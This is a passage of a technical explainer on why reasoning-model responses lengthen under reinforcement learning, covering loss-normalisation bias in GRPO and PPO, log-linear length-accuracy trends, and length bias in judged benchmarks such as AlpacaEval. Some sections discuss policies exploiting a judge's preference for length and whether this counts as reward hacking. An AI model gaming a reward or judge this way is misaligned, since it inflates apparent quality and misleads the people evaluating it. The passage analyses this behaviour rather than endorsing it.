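The training set-up rules out some other explanations. A response received 0.1 points for the correct format, another 0.9 for a correct answer, and a bonus of 0.1 for keeping to the user's language. Length affected the reward only near the limit, where it reduced the reward by up to 0.1 points. Mistral also divided the loss by the total number of tokens in a group of responses, rather than by the length of each response as GRPO does. However, the instructions encouraged long responses by telling the model to reason for "as long as you want" until it was confident of a correct answer.

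The analysis used a model with 24 billion parameters that Mistral had trained for reasoning by reinforcement learning alone. During the run Mistral saved copies of the weights, known as checkpoints. It treated each checkpoint as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The two leading directions, c₁ and c₂, define a flat surface through the space. Mistral moved the final weights w* to many positions on that surface:

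w(α₁, α₂) = w* + α₁c₁ + α₂c₂

Each pair of values for α₁ and α₂ gives a model that no training step produced. For each model, Mistral generated 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and recorded the average reward and length across all 8,192.

Reward and length rose together along one direction until responses reached the length penalty and length limit. Mistral then removed the length penalty from the reward and looked at the models whose responses averaged 1,500 to 8,000 tokens. Among these models, reward grew in proportion to the logarithm of length.

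A smaller experiment in the same paper is also consistent with this view. For programming problems, Mistral compared its usual all-or-nothing reward with one based on the fraction of tests a program passed. After 250 steps, the model trained with the fractional reward scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, and its responses had grown less in length. Mistral suspects that partial credit rewarded some incorrect programs, which could explain the lower score even if length had no effect.

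### The log-linear trend and what it implies

The same kind of relationship appears across ordinary checkpoints, with no altered weights. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance on about 10,000 competitive-programming problems. A program earned 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise, and any response over 90,000 tokens counted as wrong. They tested successive checkpoints on 456 problems from major programming contests and found that accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of average response length.

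This log-linear trend held in all of their training configurations, and they use it to compare training methods from early checkpoints. But they call it an empirical regularity of their set-up "rather than a universal law". That caution seems right, since accuracy can't exceed 100% and the trend therefore can't continue indefinitely.

The trend can be written as

accuracy(L) = a + b log₂ L

where L is the average length and a and b are constants. Doubling L always adds b, because log₂ 2L is log₂ L plus 1. The table works this out for an invented model that scores 40% at 2,000 tokens and gains five percentage points per doubling.

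| Average length (tokens) | Accuracy | Tokens added | Points gained per 1,000 added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40% | – | – |
| 4,000 | 45% | 2,000 | 2.50 |
| 8,000 | 50% | 4,000 | 1.25 |
| 16,000 | 55% | 8,000 | 0.63 |
| 32,000 | 60% | 16,000 | 0.31 |

Each five-point gain takes twice as many tokens as the previous one. The gain from an extra token keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so training without a length penalty favours longer responses until they reach a limit. Mistral's length direction shows this behaviour. With even a small penalty per token, the best policy would stop where the gain from another token had fallen to the size of the penalty.

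The computation required rises even faster. Zhang and colleagues note that with standard attention, the operation by which a model uses information from earlier tokens, computation grows with the square of the length. At about 100,000 tokens per response, one training step took roughly four hours on 256 processors.

This kind of average also doesn't show what happens on individual problems. Suppose each problem has a minimum length of reasoning below which the model fails and above which it succeeds. If those minimums are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, average accuracy will follow the formula exactly, even though extra tokens don't help with a problem once the model has passed its minimum. The log-linear trend can therefore hold even if much of the reasoning on easy problems is wasted.

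### Checkpoints differ in skill as well as length

The table shows how much extra tokens raise accuracy only if the added length causes the gain, and comparing checkpoints can't establish that. A later checkpoint produces longer responses than an earlier one, but it has also had more training. It may use better methods or make fewer mistakes, and could then score higher even with responses of the same length.

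The programming study also contains evidence that skill matters separately from length. With the basic training method, accuracy levelled off at about 0.33 once responses averaged around 70,000 tokens. Another run began with a model that Zhang and colleagues had trained to judge whether programs were correct. It reached about 0.38 at a similar length, so the extra five percentage points can't have come from longer responses.

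Another change to the method made the trend steeper by discouraging very long responses. Zhang and colleagues replaced the fixed limit of 90,000 tokens with a random one between 60,000 and 90,000. A correct response of 75,000 tokens would then earn a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. Accuracy at a given length improved, probably because the model learned to leave out unnecessary tokens it had produced under the fixed limit.

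Mistral's altered weights partly answer the objection. They add models that never occurred during training, so the relationship between length and reward isn't just a result of both rising as training went on. Mistral varied the weights along two directions, and length still predicted reward. If moving along the second direction had greatly improved skill without changing length, the points would have scattered away from the logarithmic line.

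But both directions come from the run's own checkpoints, and the model's skill and response length changed together during that run. Moving the final weights back along what Mistral calls the length direction shortens the responses, but it probably also undoes some of what the model learned about solving problems.

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) explain what a better-controlled version requires. They trained programming models from the same starting point on the same problems and varied only the strictness of the tests. A lenient reward accepted programs that passed on small inputs, while a strict one also required them to run fast enough on large inputs. Moving the weights from the lenient model towards the strict one smoothly replaced failures from slow programs with failures from incorrect ones. Because the training runs differed only in the reward,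 Zheng and colleagues could attribute this change to it. They warn that if two checkpoints differ in several respects, the direction between them mixes those differences, and behaviour beyond the trained range is hard to trace to one cause.

They also found that accuracy can fall as responses get longer. When they pushed the weights far beyond either trained model, more responses ran out of tokens before producing a usable program, and fewer problems were solved. Mistral's surface, or at least its logarithmic fit, didn't include models that had broken down in this way, since the fit stopped at 8,000 tokens.

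One test of this view for Magistral would compare two training runs from the same starting point that differed only in how much they encouraged length. A more direct test keeps the weights fixed and varies the length of the reasoning. In such tests, accuracy can peak at an intermediate length.

### Self-reflection and the "aha moment"

If longer reasoning helps because it leaves room for checking, the added text should contain more checks, and those checks should improve accuracy. DeepSeek believes it saw this happen. It describes the restart in the square-root problem as an "aha moment" and reports that the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent at one stage of training. It takes this as a sign that the model had developed a new way of reasoning.

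Liu and colleagues found that models already showed self-reflection before any reinforcement learning. They gave 500 MATH questions to several base models and searched the responses for fifteen expressions such as "recheck" and "think again". They left out "wait", the word DeepSeek counted, because it often appears where a model isn't reconsidering anything. Another language model then read the responses, and self-reflection counted only if both methods detected it. Nearly all of the base models showed some, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. In one response, the base model interrupted a calculation to write "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

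Reinforcement learning made self-reflection more common in responses. To see whether self-reflection helped, Liu and colleagues selected the questions for which at least one of eight DeepSeek-R1-Zero responses contained it. They then drew 100 responses to each question and compared the accuracy of those with and without self-reflection. In nearly half of the comparisons, the responses with self-reflection were no more accurate.

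This comparison is better than one across different questions because hard questions can't distort it. It may still understate the value of checking. A model is more likely to reconsider when an attempt is going badly, so the responses with self-reflection probably include more that were already going wrong. Self-reflection also had little room to raise accuracy on many questions, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero answers 95.9% of a standard set of 500 MATH problems correctly. Liu and colleagues add that self-reflection may help during training by leading the model to try more approaches, even if it does little for the finished model.

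MiniMax has some evidence for that last possibility. Words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait" were rare in its base model's output, and a single update that favoured one of them tended to raise its probability past the clipping limit. The word then contributed nothing to later updates on the same batch of responses. Long reasoning did not develop in these early experiments with GRPO. MiniMax switched to an algorithm that keeps such tokens in the calculation. In a test on another company's model, the new algorithm outperformed GRPO on the AIME after the same number of steps. However, it keeps all clipped tokens, so the test doesn't show that words of self-reflection alone caused the improvement.

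The model that Zhang and colleagues first trained to judge programs is stronger evidence that checking helps. During that training, the share of its accepted programs that were actually correct rose from 78% to 89%, and at the end it still recognised about 96% of correct programs. After it was then trained to write programs, it solved more problems than the ordinary model at every length. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it had become better at evaluating its own solutions as it wrote them, although the extra training may also explain the gain.

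## Third view: length grows because of how the loss is averaged

Two training runs with the same problems and reward can produce responses of different lengths, because the algorithm determines how strongly each reward changes the policy. The original GRPO divides the loss for each response by the response's length in tokens. Liu and colleagues argued in March 2025 that this division lengthens wrong answers even when the extra tokens contribute nothing, and that it may explain part of the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's response length.

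### Deriving the bias

Training is supposed to raise the expected reward, E[r(q, o)], where q is a question and o is the policy's response. The gradient of this quantity is the direction in which changing the policy's weights raises it fastest. A standard result gives it as

∇E[r] = E[(r − B) × Σₜ ∇ log π(oₜ)]

The sum runs over the tokens of the response, and ∇ log π(oₜ) is the direction that makes token oₜ more likely, given everything before it. B is a baseline, such as the average reward for the question. Subtracting it makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. Every token gets the weight r − B, regardless of the response's length.

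GRPO's objective contains an extra factor. Without clipping or the KL penalty, it is

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ

where |oᵢ| is the length of response i and ρᵢₜ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. At the start of an update every ratio is 1, and the gradient is

(1/G) Σᵢ (Aᵢ / |oᵢ|) Σₜ ∇ log π(oᵢₜ)

The weight on each token is now the advantage Aᵢ divided by the response length |oᵢ|. The standard formula would give the same update if the return from a response were Aᵢ/|oᵢ| instead of Aᵢ. Under that return, longer wrong answers get smaller penalties, and shorter right answers get larger rewards.

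Suppose a policy answers a question four times and is right twice. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The weights below leave out the factor 1/G, which is the same for all four answers.

| Answer | Length (tokens) | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 200 | +1 | 0.005 |
| Right | 400 | +1 | 0.0025 |
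| Wrong | 200 | −1 | −0.005 |
| Wrong | 800 | −1 | −0.00125 |

The update makes both wrong answers less likely, but it penalizes each token of the short one four times as strongly. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so any probability the short wrong answer loses goes to other responses, including long wrong ones. Over many updates, the policy's wrong answers get longer.

The same division also shortens right answers, so the average response doesn't necessarily get longer. The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, so if right and wrong answers have the same distribution of lengths, the push to shorten right answers is as strong as the push to lengthen wrong ones. The average then rises only if wrong answers lengthen more readily than right ones shorten. This is plausible because a right answer can lose only so much reasoning before it becomes wrong, while a wrong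 answer can grow until it reaches the token limit.

### The same division in PPO code

PPO's published objective sums the tokens' contributions without dividing by length. But Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they examined do divide by length: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. Some of this code predates GRPO.

They suspect that the habit of dividing the loss by length came from pretraining, the first stage of training on text. Developers there pack text into sequences of one fixed length, so the divisor is constant and does no harm. In reinforcement learning, responses vary in length, so the same division gives tokens in longer responses less weight.

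The PPO code in the SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero projects contained the same bias. This weakens an argument against the third view, because the longer responses in those projects could otherwise suggest that the growth had nothing to do with GRPO's formula.

### What happens when the division is removed

Liu and colleagues call their corrected algorithm Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". It divides each response's summed token loss by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by the response's length, so the four answers in the example would have weights of the same size. It also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That division gives extra weight to questions the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, because their rewards vary little.

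They compared the two algorithms on the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model, using MATH questions and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Responses kept getting longer under GRPO even after the reward had nearly stopped improving, but their length levelled off under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers than GRPO with about the same accuracy. Much of the extra length in GRPO's wrong answers was therefore padding.

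Length also rose with the reward early in the Dr. GRPO run. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by response length, so that division can't have caused the growth, and the second view may explain it. The bias also poorly explains why Magistral's responses grew, because Mistral didn't divide by the length of each response.

The experiment removed both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. The second change alters the balance between hard and easy questions, which could also affect length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. Still, Liu and colleagues found the largest difference in length among wrong answers, as the derivation predicts. In a further test on a Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining, GRPO again raised both accuracy and length, while Dr. GRPO largely prevented the growth in length. Someone who saw only the GRPO run could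 easily have concluded that the model was learning to reason at length.

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) examined the role of wrong answers in length growth. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines three or four numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, right answers lengthened only slightly, while wrong ones first shortened and then grew substantially. They also trained a version that raised the probability of the policy's own right answers and ignored the wrong ones. In that run, right and wrong answers stayed similar in length, and the length of right answers hardly changed. When training also lowered the probability of wrong answers, the growth returned.

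Selection could explain some of the growth in the length of wrong answers under GRPO. As the policy learns to solve the easier puzzles, more of its remaining wrong answers come from hard ones, which may need longer attempts. The run trained only on right answers is a partial check, because it also solved more puzzles as training went on, but its wrong answers didn't get longer in the same way.

Samineni and colleagues find no evidence that the longer responses improved reasoning, but their accuracy results are mixed. The version trained only on right answers solved 53.6% of the test puzzles, compared with 65.9% when training also used wrong answers and 71.4% under GRPO. With a smaller model, training on right answers alone did better than GRPO, at 44.0% compared with 37.7%. Leaving out wrong answers removes information about mistakes as well as any pressure on length, so neither result shows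 whether the added tokens improved accuracy.

They also attribute the bias partly to GRPO giving every token in a response the same advantage. But the standard gradient does the same without favouring any length, so the bias towards long wrong answers comes from dividing the loss by response length.

A small test in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) supports the claim that accuracy doesn't depend on the division. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on only its right answers or only its wrong ones, and compared standard GRPO with Liu and colleagues' correction in each case. On the 2024 AIME, the model trained on right answers scored 34.0% with standard GRPO and 33.7% with the correction. The model trained on wrong answers scored 35.0% with standard GRPO and 33.2% with the correction.

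Mu and colleagues report no lengths for these runs, but they tested the models again with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Under the limit, the model trained on wrong answers scored 5.3 percentage points lower, and the one trained on right answers scored 3.8 points lower. With the correction, the drops were 4.9 and 3.7 points. If the larger drops for the models trained on wrong answers reflect longer responses, training on wrong answers encourages length for some reason besides the division.

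### A rival derivation for PPO

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, also blame the loss, but they derive the effect differently. Their main result concerns PPO and depends on its value model, V. When the policy adds a token, the model's estimate of the reward changes, and the difference is the error

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where sₜ is the text before token t and rₜ is the reward that arrives with it. PPO builds the token's advantage from this error and the later ones:

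Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1 and is often 0.95. The smaller λ is, the less a token's advantage depends on what happens much later.

Fatemi and colleagues consider a response of T tokens whose only reward, r, arrives at the end. They assume that the value estimate barely changes from one token to the next, so the only large error is the last one, R = r − V, with V taken just before the final token. The final token gets an advantage of about R, the one before it λR, the one before that λ²R, and so on. For a long response these add up to about R/(1 − λ). PPO's loss is the negative of the average advantage, so when λ is below 1,

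average loss ≈ −R / (T(1 − λ))

With λ = 0.95 and R = −0.5, the loss is about 10/T, or 0.01 for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. For a right answer, R is positive, so the loss is negative and is lowest when the answer is short. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours long responses when the policy fails and short ones when it succeeds.

The approximation is less reliable for long responses. The small changes in the value estimate can add an error as large as ε/(1 − λ), where ε is the largest change at any one token. This bound stays the same as T grows, while the main term shrinks. With R = −0.5 and 10,000 tokens, the main term is guaranteed to exceed the error only if the estimate changes by less than 0.00005 at every token.

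To test the theory, they ran PPO on four olympiad problems that the starting model, a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, had failed to solve in extensive sampling. Every response received the same reward of −0.5. The responses still grew longer, and the loss fell as they did. Since no response was ever correct, PPO can't have favoured longer reasoning for being right more often. So PPO can lengthen responses without the policy learning anything about solving the problems.

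The correlation between loss and length is weaker evidence that minimising the loss caused the growth, because it would be expected in other cases too. If wrong answers lengthen for any reason, the formula gives a lower loss. The loss would also fall as the value model learned to expect −0.5, because R would then approach zero.

### Loss values and gradients

Fatemi and colleagues reason that an optimiser that minimises the loss will favour longer wrong answers because their loss is lower. But the loss is computed after the policy has generated its responses, when their lengths are already fixed. The update changes the probabilities of the tokens in those responses, without accounting for how the loss would have changed if the responses had been longer.

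We can infer little from the value of the loss in GRPO. At the start of an update, response i contributes an average loss of −Aᵢ, whatever its length. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so apart from the KL penalty, the group's total loss is also zero. But the gradient usually isn't zero, and the policy learns from it.

This difference explains most of their dispute with Liu and colleagues over GRPO. Fatemi and colleagues object that the argument about dividing by length "misses important details", because a longer response increases both the sum over tokens and the number that divides it. They are right about the value of the loss, where the two effects cancel. In the gradient, however, each token is weighted by Aᵢ/|oᵢ|, so for the same advantage, each token in a longer response gets less weight. Their own proof that GRPO tends to favour the shorter of two right answers relies on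 this factor, because it compares the gradients on the answers' first tokens, each with the advantage divided by the length.

They also calculate that leaving out the division would make the loss 1,000 to 30,000 times larger. But Liu and colleagues recommend dividing by a constant instead, which keeps the loss at a manageable size.

They also prove that when a response has a negative advantage, lowering the probability of its end token reduces the loss. This is true with or without division by length, but the update also lowers the probability of the tokens with which the response continued instead of ending. If one wrong answer stops at a certain point and another goes on, penalizing the first makes stopping there less likely, and penalizing the second makes it more likely. With equal weights these effects cancel on average, so the theorem doesn't establish a push towards longer responses.

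For PPO, the conclusion does hold for the gradient, but for a different reason. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the value model will overestimate the value of wrong answers, because its estimates start near zero and a penalty limits how fast they change. R is then negative. If the policy stops at a given point, the end token gets the full advantage R. If it continues and gives the same wrong answer 100 tokens later, the token that continued the response gets only λ¹⁰⁰R, about 0.6% of R when λ is 0.95. Training therefore discourages stopping much more than continuing, and responses grow. Once the value model correctly predicts −0.5, R is zero and this pressure disappears.

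This effect doesn't require dividing by T, and setting λ to 1 would remove it. The average loss would then be about −R at any length. If the code still divides by length, however, each token's weight in the gradient is about R/T, so the bias that Liu and colleagues described remains. Fatemi and colleagues average the loss over the response and call a λ below 1 critical for PPO, so both mechanisms may have contributed to the growth on the unsolvable problems.

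GRPO behaved differently on four unsolvable problems. All the rewards in a group were equal, so every advantage was zero and only the KL penalty remained. Responses soon shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, but the plot's caption refers to the minimum length, so typical responses may not have shrunk as far. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that short responses incur a smaller penalty. Whether failure makes responses longer therefore depends on how the algorithm turns rewards into updates.

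They also trained on sets of four AIME problems that the starting model solved between 16% and 38% of the time. Under both algorithms, responses became shorter as accuracy improved. This fits their account, in which growth comes mainly from problems the policy keeps getting wrong. They acknowledge that the extra length can sometimes help, because a long response may reach the right answer by chance and training will then reinforce it. On their account, length growth that began as an artefact of the loss could later contribute to real gains in accuracy.

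### GRPO lengthens and GSPO shortens

If the loss affects length, changing only the loss should alter how length changes during training. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, using a seven-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. They trained it once with GRPO and once with GSPO, a 2025 variant, and kept all other settings the same. Responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

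GSPO stands for group sequence policy optimization. It replaces the separate probability ratios of the tokens with one ratio for the whole response:

sᵢ = [π(oᵢ | q) / π_old(oᵢ | q)]^(1/|oᵢ|)

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Its gradient still contains Aᵢ/|oᵢ|, so GSPO has the same length bias as GRPO. The main difference is that GRPO clips individual tokens, while GSPO clips an entire response when sᵢ leaves the permitted range, so that response contributes nothing to the update.

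Liu, Yin and colleagues set that range from 0.998 to 1.0025. A wrong answer drops out once its ratio falls by 0.002, but a right answer stays in until its ratio has risen by 0.0025. They argue that more wrong answers than right ones therefore drop out. Right answers then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours shorter right answers. They say the two kinds of answer are roughly balanced in GRPO and the bias has less effect there.

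This is a reasonable explanation for the shortening under GSPO, but it doesn't fully explain why responses grew under GRPO. The reward may have favoured longer reasoning, or wrong answers may have lengthened more than right ones shortened. When the researchers added harder mathematics problems to the training data, responses under GSPO grew longer instead of shorter. They attribute this to the more complex reasoning that the problems require. Harder problems also produce more wrong answers, and the division favours longer wrong answers, so both explanations predict the reversal.

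The opposite trends in length made little difference to accuracy, so longer responses weren't a sign of much better reasoning in this comparison. Across six tests of reasoning about images, the GRPO model averaged 44.0% and the GSPO model 43.6%.

Liu, Yin and colleagues correct GSPO with a method called LUSPO, which multiplies each response's loss by its length to cancel the division in the gradient. They tested it on mathematics with a seven-billion-parameter base model and a 30-billion-parameter model that had already been trained further. Lengths in the table are averages on the validation set.

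| Model | Algorithm | Length (tokens) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Removing the division made responses longer here but shorter in the Dr. GRPO experiments. The two results are compatible because the division lengthens wrong answers and shortens right ones, so its overall effect depends on which kind dominates the update. A fall in response length can therefore be an artefact of the loss, as can a rise.

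Liu, Yin and colleagues credit the higher accuracy to longer responses, which give the model more room to explore. The results fit the second view, since removing a bias against long correct answers improved accuracy. But LUSPO changes both how much the policy learns from each response and how long its responses become. On the image tests, LUSPO averaged 45.6%, only 1.6 percentage points more than GRPO, whose responses had also grown.

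### Is a loss artefact reward hacking?

Fatemi and colleagues call this kind of growth "fundamentally different from reward hacking" because it comes from how the training code computes the loss, not from the policy exploiting a shortcut in the reward. Their run on unsolvable problems is the clearest example, since the measured reward never rose.

One could object that the policy is still exploiting a faulty objective. GRPO's updates follow an objective that divides the advantage by the response's length, so a long wrong answer scores better than a short one. The developers meant to reward correctness but unknowingly also reduced the penalty for wrong answers when they were long. This resembles reward hacking in that the policy improves on a quantity nobody meant to optimise.

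Fatemi and colleagues' distinction is still the more useful one, because the two problems have different symptoms and remedies. If a reward model scores longer answers higher, padding raises the reward, and the remedy is to change the reward. A loss artefact can make length keep growing after the reward has levelled off, as it did in Liu and colleagues' GRPO run, and fixing it means changing the loss. Adding a length penalty to the reward might hide a loss artefact, but it would also penalise answers that have to be long to be correct.

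## Do judged answers still win at equal length?

When a person, a reward model or a language model judges two answers, the longer one can win either because the judge favours length itself or because the extra text contains something the reader needed. Comparing answers of equal length removes the effect of that bias, but it also removes the advantage a longer answer earns by being more useful.

Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. Before training, a model answers "yes" in one sentence. After training, it also gives the dose above which the combination becomes dangerous. A judge may prefer the second answer for its warning, its length, or both. Shortening it to the length of the first would probably mean leaving out the warning.

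Length is a mediator, a variable through which one thing affects another. Training changes the answer's content, the content changes the length, and the length may change the verdict. Adjusting for length removes any effect that passes through it. If a win survives the adjustment, the answers have probably improved in some way besides length. If the win disappears, the judge may have been biased toward length, or the improvement may have consisted of useful additions. The non-length reward gain that Singhal and colleagues report is ambiguous in the same way.

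### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions of the kind people give a chatbot. The tested model and a baseline model both answer each instruction, and a judge model estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge, and developers could raise a model's win rate by making its answers wordier. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

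Like Stiennon and colleagues, they fitted a logistic regression. For a model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, the prediction is

P(m wins) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γₓ)

The difference θ_m − θ_b is the model's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of d across instructions. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so each extra sentence matters less than the one before. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model depend on length. In the last term, γₓ represents how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and the ψ coefficients let that difficulty matter more for some models than for others.

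Dubois and colleagues first estimated the difficulties from all the models on the leaderboard together. They then fitted the other coefficients separately for each model, so that a new entry wouldn't change existing scores. To get the length-controlled win rate, they removed the length term by setting d to zero and averaged the predictions over the 805 instructions. A baseline compared with itself still scores 50%.

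The adjustment was tested on models prompted either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one. After length control, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. The detailed answers' advantage had almost vanished, which suggests that it came mostly from the judge's bias toward longer answers. The concise answers were still about eight points short of 50%, perhaps because they left out something useful, although an incomplete adjustment could have the same effect.

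The adjustment also brought the leaderboard closer to Chatbot Arena, a website where people submit prompts and vote between two anonymous models' answers. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with the Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The bootstrap p-value for the improvement was 0.07, so the evidence is only suggestive. The closer match suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favoured length more than people did. Arena users vote on answers of whatever length the models write, so they may favour length too.

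Adjusting for length changed some scores a great deal. A version of GPT-4 whose answers averaged 1,140 characters rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. An open model trained on preferences, which produced 16 answers and kept the best, averaged 2,616 characters and fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, losing eight places. The largest losses in rank were among open models trained with RLHF, and Dubois and colleagues suspect that these had exploited the judge's bias. Many of those models still won a substantial share of comparisons after the adjustment. But the leaderboard compares them with GPT-4 Turbo, not with the same models before RLHF, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement from RLHF remains.

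Deliberately shortening answers can exploit the length adjustment. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of a set of GPT-4 answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to short length and predicted a 25.9% win rate at equal length. That prediction credited the model with long answers it never wrote. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the predicted win rate to 12.2%.

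A simpler adjustment calculates the win rate separately for instructions where the model wrote more than the baseline and those where it wrote less, then averages the two. The same attack raised this score by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression with the penalty, because a handful of answers can determine one group's win rate.

### When the lengths don't overlap

The regression can separate length from quality only if the model's answers are sometimes longer than the baseline's and sometimes about as long or shorter. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this condition, which statisticians call positivity or overlap. If a model always writes more than the baseline, the data contain no evidence about how well it would do at the baseline's length.

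Suppose, for example, that a model's answers are on average 1,900 characters longer than the baseline's, with a standard deviation of 500. The length term is then almost a constant, because tanh(d / s) is above 0.94 on nearly every instruction. If the model wins 60% of comparisons and we leave out the instruction term, its general advantage and φ must add up to about 0.4. The table gives three pairs of values that do.

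| General advantage | φ | Predicted win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 60% |
| 0 | 0.4 | 50% |
| −0.4 | 0.8 | 40% |

All three fit the verdicts almost equally well, but they imply different conclusions about whether the model is better than the baseline. The penalty on φ that guards against truncation pushes the fit toward the first row, so it could leave a consistently verbose model's score almost uncorrected, even though correction matters most for such a model.

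D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect this happened in one of their experiments. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on answers by GPT-4 Turbo, and its responses grew by 1,883 characters on average. The model's length-controlled score rose by 7.0 points, but on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known correct answers, the best checkpoint gained only 2.5 points.

This evidence is weak. On a later set of MixEval-Hard questions, the best checkpoint gained 5.1 points, much closer to the AlpacaEval result. Answers from another of their models grew by 12,669 characters, and its score on length-controlled AlpacaEval fell by 22.3 points, so a large increase in length doesn't guarantee a high adjusted score. The logical objection holds even if this case isn't an example of it. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting a model for shorter or longer answers when the lengths of its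 natural answers don't overlap with the baseline's.

The equal-length comparison on WebGPT had the same problem, and a statistical adjustment can't make up for missing answers in either case.

### Separating length from content inside the reward model

Developers can try to remove the effect of length from the reward before training the policy, instead of correcting the judge's verdict afterwards. If the policy's answers then improve without getting longer, or improve more at a given length, the ordinary reward had been training the policy to write longer answers at the expense of better ones.

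In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a reward model with two output layers, or heads, on a shared network. They trained both heads on the same human preferences, with a loss that encouraged the first head's scores to correlate with length and the second's to be uncorrelated with it. During reinforcement learning, they used only the second head.

To evaluate the method, the researchers trained policies under many settings and plotted a judge model's score against average answer length. For each method, they found the Pareto front, the runs for which no other run scored higher with answers of the same average length or shorter. They could then compare methods at the same average length. Because the policies actually write at different lengths, this comparison doesn't require guessing how a verbose policy would score if it wrote less.

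ODIN's front was higher than the ordinary reward model's under both PPO and ReMax, a simpler algorithm without a value model. This held even though the search over settings was larger for the ordinary reward model and included reward limits and length penalties. A length penalty improved the ordinary model's results, but less than ODIN did. A stronger KL penalty restrained length growth but lowered the judge's score. At a given length, policies did better when their reward didn't correlate with length. But the comparison equalises only average length, so the two policies might still distribute their words differently across questions.

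The method assumes that whatever varies with length is irrelevant to quality. If people prefer the longer answers in the data because they cover more, the length head will learn some of the reward for coverage, and Chen and colleagues discard that head.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, had earlier used two separate networks in a design called a product of experts. The main expert was a seven-billion-parameter model. The bias-only expert was much smaller, with 560 million parameters, and learned at a higher rate, because small models trained this way tend to pick up simple patterns. Shen and colleagues also added random noise to its input to obscure the meaning of the text while leaving its length intact. The combined score for an answer y to a prompt x is proportional to the product of the two:

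r̂(x, y) ∝ r_main(x, y) × r_bias(x, y)

Both experts were trained together to predict which answer people preferred. When the small expert already predicts a preference from length, the main expert gains little from learning the same shortcut, and it learns more from pairs in which length would predict the wrong answer. PPO then uses only the main expert.

The loss has no term for length, so the method depends on the small, bias-only expert learning length and little else. Its size affects whether it does. In a test with BLOOMZ models, the bias-only expert predicted the preferred answer 56.4% of the time at 560 million parameters and 66.7% at 7.1 billion, close to the main expert's 67.5%. Zhao, Cai and colleagues found that people preferred the longer answer in 58% of test pairs from Anthropic's preference data, which Shen and colleagues also used. The small expert's score is below that rate,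 so it might have learned only length. The large one's is well above it, so it had almost certainly learned about content as well, and discarding it would discard some of that knowledge.

PPO lengthened the answers of a policy based on Alpaca, an instruction-following version of Llama, by 34% with the ordinary reward model and by 14% with the main expert. When human evaluators compared the two sets of answers, the shorter ones won 57.5% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. A preference for length would have worked against the shorter answers, so this result is harder to dismiss than a win at equal length. Shen and colleagues caution that the human evaluation was small.

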